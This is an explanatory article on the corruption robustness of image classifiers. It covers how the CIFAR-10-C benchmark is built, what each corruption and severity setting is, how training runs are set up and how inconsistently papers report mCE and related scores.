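# Robustness of image classifiers to common corruptions during training, and the CIFAR-10-C benchmark

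## What are common corruptions, and what does it mean to be robust to them?

Common corruptions are changes to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that arise independently of the classifier. A sensor adds noise in dim light, a moving camera blurs the scene, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. People cope with most of these changes, but image classifiers, which assign each image to one category from a fixed list, often cope badly. A classifier that labels almost every clean photograph correctly can fail on a large share of the same photographs once they are grainy or out of focus. Corruption robustness is the ability to label such images correctly. The usual benchmark for small images is CIFAR-10-C, which the computer scientists Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They made it by applying 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test images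 of an older dataset, CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10 and its classifiers

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000, with exactly 1,000 per class, are for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by typing nouns into search engines. Many of those pictures did not match their search term, so the three researchers paid students to pick out good ones. The classes do not overlap. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

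At this size, a picture has only 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and some of the pictures are hard for people to classify too. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) cites a human accuracy of about 94%, which Andrej Karpathy reported in 2011.

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses convolutional networks, which turn an image's 3,072 numbers into ten, one per class. Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the input, and at each position the layer computes φ(wᵀx + b), in the notation of *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016). Here x is the patch of input under the grid, w the weights, b a constant, and φ a simple non-linear function. Shallow layers, the ones nearest the image, respond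 to edges, colours and fine texture, and deeper layers combine those responses into patterns closer to whole objects. A last step, the softmax, rescales the ten numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. They can then be used as probabilities, and the class with the largest is the predicted label. Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, so one percentage point is 100 images.

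### One training run

The weights start out random, and accuracy is near 10%, the same as guessing. Training then repeats one operation, called a gradient step, many thousands of times. In each step, the program runs a batch of training images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network has given the correct classes low probabilities. It then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

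*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family of networks, gives a good example of standard training, meaning training on clean images with random flips and crops and nothing aimed at robustness. Each batch holds 128 images, so one pass through the training set, called an epoch, takes about 391 steps. Before each use, the program pads the image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window and sometimes mirrors it, so the network rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. The learning rate starts at 0.1, drops to 0.01 after 32,000 steps (about 82 epochs) and to 0.001 after 48,000 (about 123 epochs), and training stops at 64,000 steps (about 164 epochs). The high rate early on makes fast progress, and the lower rates later let the weights settle.

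The 110-layer network in the same paper needed a lower learning rate of 0.01 for roughly the first epoch, until its training error fell below 80%. It reached a clean accuracy of 93.6% in the best of five runs and 93.4% on average. Later designs do better with similar training methods. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes training for 300 epochs and cutting the learning rate at epochs 150 and 225. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) measured about 96% for two networks of that design in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. A clean accuracy of around 95% is therefore ordinary.

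Steps are a poor unit for comparing training runs because batch sizes differ. A run in *On residual network depth* (2025) takes 160,000 steps with batches of 64, or about 200 epochs. That is two and a half times as many steps as the ResNet recipe, but only a quarter more passes through the data. Epochs are a better unit, but the same epoch can fall at different stages of different runs. Jordan's fastest method raises the learning rate for the first fifth of training, then lowers it steadily to zero, and reaches 94% accuracy in under ten epochs, or 3.29 seconds on one graphics processor. A slightly larger version needs 15 epochs to reach 95%. A ResNet run has barely begun by epoch ten, so a claim that something happens "early in training" should specify the training recipe.

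To see how a network changes during training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of its weights at chosen moments, and test each copy as if it were a finished classifier. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this after every epoch in *Accuracy on the Line*. Checkpoints matter because a network keeps changing after it classifies nearly all of its training images correctly. Recht and colleagues note that the deep networks they studied usually label all of the training images correctly by the end of training but still mislabel several percent of the test images.

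### When the test images differ from the training images

The standard assumption is that training and test images are random draws from one distribution, D, so a classifier that does well on 10,000 fresh draws will do about as well on the next 10,000. Under distribution shift, the images a classifier receives in use come from some other distribution. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, separate shifts in how the images look (covariate shift) from shifts in how common each class is (label shift) and in which label goes with which image (concept shift). Their example of covariate shift is a medical network that was trained on one hospital's scans and does worse on scans from another hospital's equipment. Common corruptions are also covariate shifts, since fog changes how an image of a truck looks but not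 its correct label.

Less visible shifts can also lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, now called CIFAR-10.1, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They went back to Tiny Images, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, had one author select candidates and another filter them, and removed near-duplicates of the old images. They ran no classifier until the set of about 2,000 images was complete, then tested 30. Networks that scored about 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one, and the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%.

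Years of tuning against the same 10,000 test images do not seem to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test set, since the newest record-holders should then have lost the most, and they lost the least. This is so even though CIFAR-10 was a likely place for tuning to inflate scores because, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), its small size has kept it accessible to more researchers for longer. Accuracy on the new set rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old one, by about 1.6 points for each point. Sampling error was too small to explain the gap, and near-duplicates between the old training and test images could account for at most one point. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely raised one network's accuracy, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. Recht and colleagues attributed the gap to a small distribution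 shift that they had failed to avoid. That seems right, but "distribution shift" here is close to a label for whatever the other explanations leave unexplained.

Shangyun Lu and colleagues made a second attempt, CIFAR-10.2, in 2020. Its 12,000 images also come from Tiny Images, but different annotators labelled them. Miller and colleagues use the 2,000 images set aside for testing. *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting what individual units in a network respond to, reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The units responded to nearly the same things in both datasets, but CIFAR-10.2 contains many mislabelled and difficult images, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the test set.

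Corrupted test sets avoid this problem. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same object and label, so when a classifier gets the original right and the foggy copy wrong, the fog caused the error. The drawback is that the shift is artificial, whereas CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 consist of real photographs.

### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as

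$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

A corruption c turns an image x, drawn from the ordinary distribution D with true label y, into the altered image c(x). The classifier is correct if its answer f(c(x)) is still y. The probability P is how often this happens over all images for one corruption. The expected value E then averages P over the set of corruptions C, weighting each by how often it occurs in the world.

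Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of foggy images and 50% of noisy ones. If fog and noise are equally common, its robustness is 65%. If nine in ten corrupted images are foggy, as they might be for a camera in a harbour, the same classifier's robustness is 77%. Nobody knows the true frequencies, so any benchmark has to choose a list of corruptions and a weight for each, and its score approximates robustness only as well as those choices match how often each corruption really occurs. Wang and colleagues also require that the training images contain none of the corruptions in C, since otherwise the score would reflect training on those particular corruptions.

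Much of the research on robustness concerns something else. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone has calculated in order to make a given classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where δ is the change added to the pixels and b a small budget that limits its size. The average has become a minimum: what counts is accuracy under the most damaging change within the budget, and an attacker normally works that change out afresh for each image. The result is often invisible to a person. Common corruptions are usually plain to see, and they are the same whichever classifier is under test, so one fixed set of corrupted images can serve for every network.

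Neither measure can replace the other, because a classifier with good average performance can still fail badly on one corruption, and a guarantee about tiny changes does not cover large ones such as thick fog. Dodge and Karam thought carefully chosen noise was unlikely to occur in practice, whereas poor image quality is very common. Many papers use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness, which can mislead readers.

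### Studies before 2019

Before Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote their definition, several groups had shown that distorting images could make classifiers less accurate. Dodge and Karam took four networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 10,000 photographs under five distortions. Compression did little harm until the quality was very low, and the networks also stayed fairly accurate when contrast fell. But even moderate blur reduced accuracy considerably, and under the heavier noise levels the networks averaged less than 20% accuracy on pictures that people could still recognise easily. In 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by scattering random bright and dark pixels over its inputs.

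Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three well-known networks on the same task. People in a laboratory saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, in nearly 83,000 trials across twelve kinds of distortion. People and networks were about equally accurate when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for blur and noise.

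The natural remedy is to add distorted images to the training set, and Geirhos and colleagues tried that too. A network trained on one distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a wide margin, so nothing in the design of the networks prevented them from handling noise. But the improvement did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on every distortion but one hardly helped. Accuracy on the noise left out stayed at 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues had similarly found in 2016 that further training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for the others.

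All these experiments tested fully trained networks, most of them on photographs far larger than CIFAR-10's, so they don't show how the weakness develops during training. Training on clean images rewards a network only for classifying clean images correctly. Any accuracy it gains on corrupted images is a by-product, and there are reasons to expect that accuracy to develop in quite different ways. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, and on foggy CIFAR-10 images, tracks clean accuracy from epoch to epoch, but that clean accuracy is a much weaker predictor for some corruptions, especially Gaussian noise. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, argue that the shallow layers are most robust early in training and that standard training then erodes this robustness.

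The two findings may be compatible, because "more robust" can mean either higher accuracy on corrupted images or a smaller drop from clean accuracy. If clean accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while accuracy on corrupted images rises from 65% to 74%, the network is more robust in the first sense but less robust in the second, because the drop has grown from 15 points to 21. We can therefore ask, at every epoch of a training run, how accuracy on corrupted images changes when clean accuracy rises.

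## How is CIFAR-10-C made?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C by running the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a set of short image-processing programs and publishing the results. Researchers can therefore test a network on the same corrupted images after every epoch. The programs were designed for ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and CIFAR-10-C is one of several smaller versions of that dataset. Both have 15 main corruptions in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each corruption has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich included many corruptions because they wanted a better score to indicate better robustness in general. A fixed list also stops researchers from reporting only the corruptions on which their own method does well.

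Most of the programs take each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, a whole number from 0 to 255, and divide it by 255. They then alter the result, clip it to between 0 and 1, and multiply by 255 again. Each corruption has five settings, one per severity, which differ with the size of the image. The settings below are for images up to 32 pixels wide and come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library with a module adapted from the original code. The module follows that code closely, but it has its own version of motion blur and a faster loop for glass blur, so its results for those two corruptions may not match the published images exactly.

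### Noise

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light. The program adds a random amount to every colour value x:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad z \sim N(0,1)$$

Here z is a new random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets the strength, which is 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for severities 1 to 5. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 240, 128 and 20, and the three draws are +1, +0.8 and −1.25.

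| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 240 | 128 | 20 |
| Divided by 255 | 0.941 | 0.502 | 0.078 |
| Severity 1, after adding 0.04z | 0.981 | 0.534 | 0.028 |
| Severity 1, final value | 250 | 136 | 7 |
| Severity 5, after adding 0.10z | 1.041 | 0.582 | −0.047 |
| Severity 5, after clipping | 1 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Severity 5, final value | 255 | 148 | 0 |

The table uses the same draws twice so that the severities can be compared, but the program makes new draws each time it runs. A typical change is about 10 levels out of 255 at severity 1 and about 25 at severity 5. Clipping weakens the noise in very bright and very dark areas. For example, a pure white value can only get darker, so half of all draws leave it unchanged.

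Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reach a sensor varies by chance. To simulate it, the program multiplies x by a constant c, draws a random count with that average from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), and divides the count by c. The typical error is √(x/c), so bright areas get more noise than dark ones. The constant falls from 500 at severity 1 to 50 at severity 5. For a mid-grey value of 0.5, this raises the error from about 0.03 to 0.10, the same as for Gaussian noise at severity 5.

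Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and can be caused by bit errors. It sets a random 1% of colour values to the minimum or maximum at severity 1, and 7% at severity 5. Because it treats red, green and blue separately, the image fills with coloured dots. At severity 5, about one pixel in five has at least one wrong value.

### Blur

Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by averaging each pixel over a small disc around it. The disc's radius is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 pixels at severities 1 to 5. A disc with a radius below one pixel contains only the pixel itself, so at the first three severities all the blur comes from a second step, a slight smoothing meant to soften the disc's edge. At severity 1, about 84% of each pixel's new value still comes from the pixel itself. Severity 4 averages a pixel with its four direct neighbours, and severity 5 averages the whole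 three-by-three block.

Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. The program blurs the image slightly, shuffles pixels at random over distances of at most one pixel, and blurs again. At severities 4 and 5, it shuffles the pixels twice.

Motion blur, as from a fast-moving camera, smears the image along a straight line. The program picks the line's angle at random from a range of 90 degrees, and the smear gets longer with severity. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object. It averages the image with copies of itself enlarged in steps of 1%, up to about 5% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The centre of the picture stays fairly sharp, while details near the edge smear outwards by up to three pixels.

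### Weather

The snow corruption takes the most steps. The program fills a blank layer with random grey values, enlarges it slightly at the higher severities, and deletes everything below a threshold so that only scattered flakes remain. It then smears the flakes along a steep random angle so that they appear to be falling. Finally, it whitens the photograph a little and adds the flakes twice, the second time upside down.

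The frost corruption imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, using real photographs of frost. The program picks a photograph, shrinks it to a fifth of its size, cuts out a random 32-by-32-pixel piece and adds it to the image. At severity 5, the result is 75% of the original's brightness plus 45% of the frost's. The code lists six photographs but picks at random from only the first five.

Fog needs a cloud pattern. The program makes one with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid of heights and repeatedly fills in the points between them. Each new point is the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink with every round. If f is the finished pattern, scaled from 0 to 1, and m is the brightest value in the image, then

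$$x' = \frac{m\,(x + a f)}{m + a}$$

with a equal to 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5. In an image that contains pure white (m = 1), the differences between the photograph's own pixels shrink to 1/(1 + a) of what they were. That is 83% at severity 1 and 40% at severity 5. The offsets also shrink more slowly at high severity, by a factor of 1.75 per round instead of 3, so thick fog is patchier than thin fog.

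Brightness is in the weather family because it varies with daylight. The program converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value (lightness), then raises the value by 0.05 at severity 1 and 0.3 at severity 5.

### Digital

Low contrast can come from poor lighting or from the colour of the object. The program moves every value in a colour channel towards that channel's average over the whole image, keeping 75%, 50%, 40%, 30% or 15% of the original distance.

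An elastic transform stretches and squeezes parts of the image, and it is harder to match to any one real condition. The program first skews the whole picture by moving three anchor points at random, then shifts individual pixels according to a smooth random pattern. Raising the severity changes the kind of distortion as well as its strength. At severity 1 the program only skews the picture, moving the anchor points up to 2.6 pixels in each direction. At severity 5 the anchor points move less than one pixel, and most of the distortion comes from the shifts of individual pixels.

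Pixelation occurs when software enlarges a low-resolution picture. To reproduce this, the program shrinks the image to 30, 28, 27, 24 or 20 pixels across and enlarges it back to 32. For JPEG compression, the program saves the image as a JPEG at quality 80, 65, 58, 50 or 40 and reopens it. Lower quality makes the file smaller and the blocks more visible.

### How strong is each severity?

The corruptions have the same names in ImageNet-C, but its settings are much harsher.

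| Setting, severities 1 to 5 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Defocus blur, radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Fog, strength a | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Contrast, share kept | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| JPEG quality | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

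The strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C has the same strength setting as the mildest in ImageNet-C, and its lowest JPEG quality setting is higher than ImageNet-C's highest. The widest defocus disc is 3 pixels across in CIFAR-10-C and 21 in ImageNet-C, but both are about 9% of the image width (32 and 224 pixels), so the difference in blur mostly reflects image size. Image size doesn't explain the difference in noise, because σ measures the change to each pixel, and CIFAR-10-C's noise is milder. However, a small image has fewer pixels, so less noise may be enough to hide an object.

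This matters to anyone who recomputes the corruptions. The ready-made PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, and noise at ImageNet-C's severity 5 would be almost four times as strong as the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) also reported, in an earlier version of their paper titled *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, that tests on images of CIFAR-10's size, 32 by 32 pixels, did not predict corruption robustness on larger images.

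Severities are not comparable between corruptions either. Severity 3 is only the third of five settings for a given corruption. Each list of settings has its own units, and nothing in the code makes fog at severity 3 as hard as noise at severity 3. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrated severities with two standard measures of how far an altered image departs from the original. It combined four of the benchmark's corruptions with six of its own, and chose the strongest level so that accuracy fell clearly but stayed above chance.

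### The four extra corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich added one more corruption to each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. They meant these as validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method before the final test. Without them, researchers would be tempted to tune their methods on the 15 test corruptions and would then overestimate how robust those methods were.

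Speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise, except that the program multiplies each random amount by the pixel's value, so bright areas get more noise. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight. Spatter imitates drops on a lens, with pale water at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at 4 and 5. Saturate changes how colourful the image is, as photo editing often does. Severities 1 and 2 cut the saturation to 30% and 10%, while severities 3 to 5 increase it.

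Gaussian blur is more similar to the test corruptions than validation data should be. At its first three severities, defocus blur amounts to a small Gaussian blur, with widths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 pixels. Gaussian blur itself has widths of 0.4 and 0.6 at severities 1 and 2, so these images should be almost identical to defocus blur at severities 1 and 3. The sizes in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, which repackages the images in compressed form, are consistent with this. The two sets with a width of 0.4 take up 21.30 and 21.29 mebibytes, and the two with a width of 0.6 take up 19.73 and 19.71. Tuning a method on the mild Gaussian blurs is therefore, in effect, tuning it on part of the test.

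### From images to files

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the finished images in January 2019 in a public record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019). Each corruption has one file, an array of 50,000 images. The first 10,000 are the test images at severity 1, the next 10,000 are the same images at severity 2, and so on up to severity 5. The file labels.npy holds the correct classes for every corruption file. To load severity s, the TorchUncertainty library takes the images from position 10,000(s − 1) up to 10,000s and the labels at the same positions.

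Applying the 15 main corruptions at 5 severities to 10,000 photographs produces 750,000 images, and applying all 19 produces 950,000. At 3,072 bytes each, the full set comes to 2.9 gigabytes, which is the size of the download. It contains only 10,000 distinct photographs, each in 95 altered versions. The photographs are in the same order for every corruption and severity, so a researcher can take one photograph and check at which severity of each corruption a network starts to misclassify it.

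The same record contains CIFAR-10-P, a companion dataset of short image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame. It is used to test how often a classifier's prediction changes over a sequence.

CIFAR-10-C stores pixel values directly, which avoids adding JPEG damage to the intended corruption. ImageNet-C images have some of this damage because they are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files.

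### What is random and what is fixed

Nine of the 15 main corruptions involve chance: the three kinds of noise, glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and the elastic transform. Each foggy image, for example, has its own cloud pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich included this variation on purpose because real corruptions also vary at a given strength. The other six (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) always turn the same input into the same output.

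The randomly generated corruptions are saved in the image files, so everyone who downloads CIFAR-10-C tests on the same noise and the same clouds. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces the authors' instructions, which strongly recommend using the stored images instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent". Fixed images are especially useful for studying training. If a network scores 70% on them at one checkpoint and 72% at a later one, the difference comes from the network's weights, since the noise has not changed.

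### The rule about training data

CIFAR-10-C contains only test images and is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. People do this well. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of new Instagram filters, which people can handle without practice. The task is much easier for a network trained on the test corruptions, as experiments by Geirhos and colleagues showed.

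The 2018 version of the rule barred networks from training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. It allowed training on any other images, including the extra corruptions, which could also be used for validation. The 2019 paper discourages training on the test corruptions and says researchers should state clearly whether they have done so. It allows random crops, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. The boundary is unclear because a permitted distortion can closely resemble a test corruption, as Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

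The rule also applies to images outside the published files, since anyone with the code can apply the same corruptions to the 50,000 training images. Some researchers have good reasons to do this. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a method that has to learn from examples what a corruption looks like. Its training data consisted of 12 corruptions at severity 5, or 600,000 corrupted training images, and three of the extra corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) served as the unfamiliar ones. This design suits the method's purpose, but the resulting accuracy on the 12 corruptions is not comparable with that of a network trained only on clean images. Gaussian blur is also a fairly easy test of performance on unfamiliar corruptions for a network that has already trained on four other blurs.

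Some researchers include the four extra corruptions in the test. For instance, *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) reports averages over all 19 corruptions. This is legitimate if nobody has used the extras to tune the method, but the average covers a different set of images from the usual average over 15 corruptions.

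## How is a classifier scored on CIFAR-10-C?

Researchers compute every CIFAR-10-C score from a network's error on the clean test images and its error on each of the 75 corrupted versions of them. Some scores measure how often the network fails on corrupted images, and others measure how much worse it does on them than on clean ones.

### Errors and their average

Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of the 10,000 images with corruption c at severity s that the network mislabels, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error on the unaltered images. The simplest score is the average over the five severities and the 15 main corruptions:

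$$\bar{E} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

Corrupted accuracy is $1-\bar{E}$. All 75 sets have equal weight, so 100 extra mistakes on one set raise its error by one percentage point and the average by only 0.013 points.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, a paper on training with randomly altered and blended images, use this average for CIFAR-10-C. They call the part for a single corruption the unnormalised corruption error, or uCE. Their text describes it as an average over severities, but the formula they print is a sum:

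$$\text{uCE}_c = \sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

The results in the paper are averages, although the printed formula omits the division by five. Four networks with standard training had errors between 26.9% and 30.8%, whereas sums would have been five times as large, up to 154%. Anyone implementing the formula needs to add the division.

### Dividing by AlexNet's error

Hendrycks and Dietterich included a further step when they designed the score for ImageNet-C. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does), and they wanted errors on different corruptions to be more comparable. They therefore divided a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012:

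$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. A 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7 on ImageNet-C, meaning its error averaged about 77% of AlexNet's.

The division also changes how much each corruption counts. Here is an invented example with only two corruptions:

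| | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 35% | 100 |
| Network A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 75 |
| Network B | 42% | 6% | 24% | 65 |

Network A makes fewer mistakes in total, but network B has the better mCE. The reference model makes few mistakes on brightness, so mCE counts one point of error there six times as much as one point on noise. Neither the total nor mCE weights corruptions by how often they occur in practice.

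Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even a model that is always wrong. Dividing by that model's error of 100% changes nothing, so mCE with this baseline equals the plain average error. Any baseline gives a usable scale, but as the example shows, the choice can affect which network scores better.

Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually don't divide by AlexNet's error, and AugMix didn't either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the division as a convention for ImageNet and don't explain why they left it out for CIFAR-10-C. One likely reason is that AlexNet was designed for ImageNet. Someone would have to adapt it to 32-pixel images and retrain it, and every published score would then depend on how they did so. The undivided error is also easier to interpret, since an error of 27% means an accuracy of 73% on the corrupted images.

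Many authors nevertheless use "mCE" for the average error without dividing it by AlexNet's error. Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) define mCE in *ODF-Net* as 100 minus the average accuracy on corrupted images, and warn in a footnote that their values are not directly comparable with the version divided by AlexNet's error.

### What recent papers report

Other papers use the same name for yet another measure. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) divides each compressed network's error on CIFAR-10-C by the error of the same network before compression. The best score is 76.7, for a 50-layer ResNet, which means it made 23% less error than its uncompressed version. The 50-layer ResNet above has the same score on ImageNet-C only by coincidence. Part of the gain probably comes from better accuracy in general, because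 accuracy on clean images also rose from 88% to 92.7% after compression. The scores also don't show which compressed network makes the fewest mistakes. A compressed VGG-19 (an older design) scored 98.4, close to its original's 100, but both versions labelled only about three-quarters of the clean images correctly.

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports an mCE of 94.2 on CIFAR-10-C for an ordinary network and 42.5 for one trained with AugMix. The ordinary network scores 186 on Gaussian noise, and since no error rate can exceed 100%, these scores must be errors divided by those of a reference model, which the paper does not name. The AugMix paper reports errors between 10.9% and 15.0% for networks trained with the method. A reader who mistook the 42.5 for a plain error rate would conclude that AugMix did about three to four times worse in the later tests.

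AR2's own score of 30.4 combines results from 15 networks, each trained further on one corruption at severity 3 and then tested on that corruption. The AugMix score, by contrast, comes from a single network that was not trained on any of the test corruptions.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses "mCE" for the error on one corruption, averaged over severities and written as a fraction, such as 0.459 for Gaussian noise. Averaging the 15 values it lists gives the usual average, 35.8%. One of its graphs covers only five corruptions, including Gaussian blur, which is one of the four extra corruptions.

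The number of corruptions varies too. Wang and colleagues count 19 in the CIFAR version of the benchmark but 15 in ImageNet-C. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) averages over all 19, as does *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, which reports each severity separately.

Some papers use only severity 5. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, do this in a study of networks that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled test images. The choice makes a large difference. An ordinary network tested by Zhang, Shen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.8% and these accuracies on corrupted images:

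| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 73.9% | 84.7% |

One paper could report 84.7% for this network and another 73.9%, and both would be correct.

| Paper | Corruptions | Severities | Main score for corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 15 | All, averaged | Undivided error |
| Patel and colleagues | 15 | All, averaged | Undivided error, called mCE |
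| Da Silva and colleagues | 15 | All, averaged | Error divided by the uncompressed network's |
| Zhang, Wang and Zhao | 15 | All, averaged | Error divided by an unnamed model's |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | 19 | Each, and averaged | Accuracy, and share of clean accuracy kept |
| *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* | 19 | Each | Accuracy and quality of confidence estimates |
| Nam and colleagues | 15 | 5 only | Quality of confidence estimates, with accuracy |

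Two published scores are on the same scale if they cover the same corruptions and severities and either use the same reference model or both use none. The 27.5% error of one standard network in the AugMix paper and the 29.8% error of the standard 18-layer ResNet in ODF-Net are on the same scale. The difference is still hard to interpret, because the networks have different designs and the first trained for 200 epochs and the second for 40. To credit a method with an improvement, researchers need to train the same network with and without it.

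Scores also vary by chance between training runs. When Patel and colleagues trained their standard 18-layer ResNet three times from different random starting points, the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points for clean accuracy, 1.2 for corrupted accuracy and 3.75 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. A gap of one or two points in corrupted accuracy between single runs of two methods could therefore easily be due to chance.

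### Comparing corrupted with clean accuracy

All the scores so far can improve simply because a network gets better at classifying images of any kind. To separate this from robustness, researchers compare a network's results on corrupted images with its own results on clean ones. The simplest comparison is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy:

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}} = \bar{E} - E_{\text{clean}}$$

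Hendrycks and Dietterich's version of this is the relative mCE. They were thinking of a classifier that rarely fails on clean images but fails often once they are corrupted. Such a classifier can have a better mCE than one that is mediocre on both, even though corruption harms it more. For each corruption, the relative score divides the network's increase in error by AlexNet's:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

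The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The original paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error once instead of at each severity. Wang and colleagues include them. Without dividing by AlexNet's result, the relative mCE is the accuracy drop.

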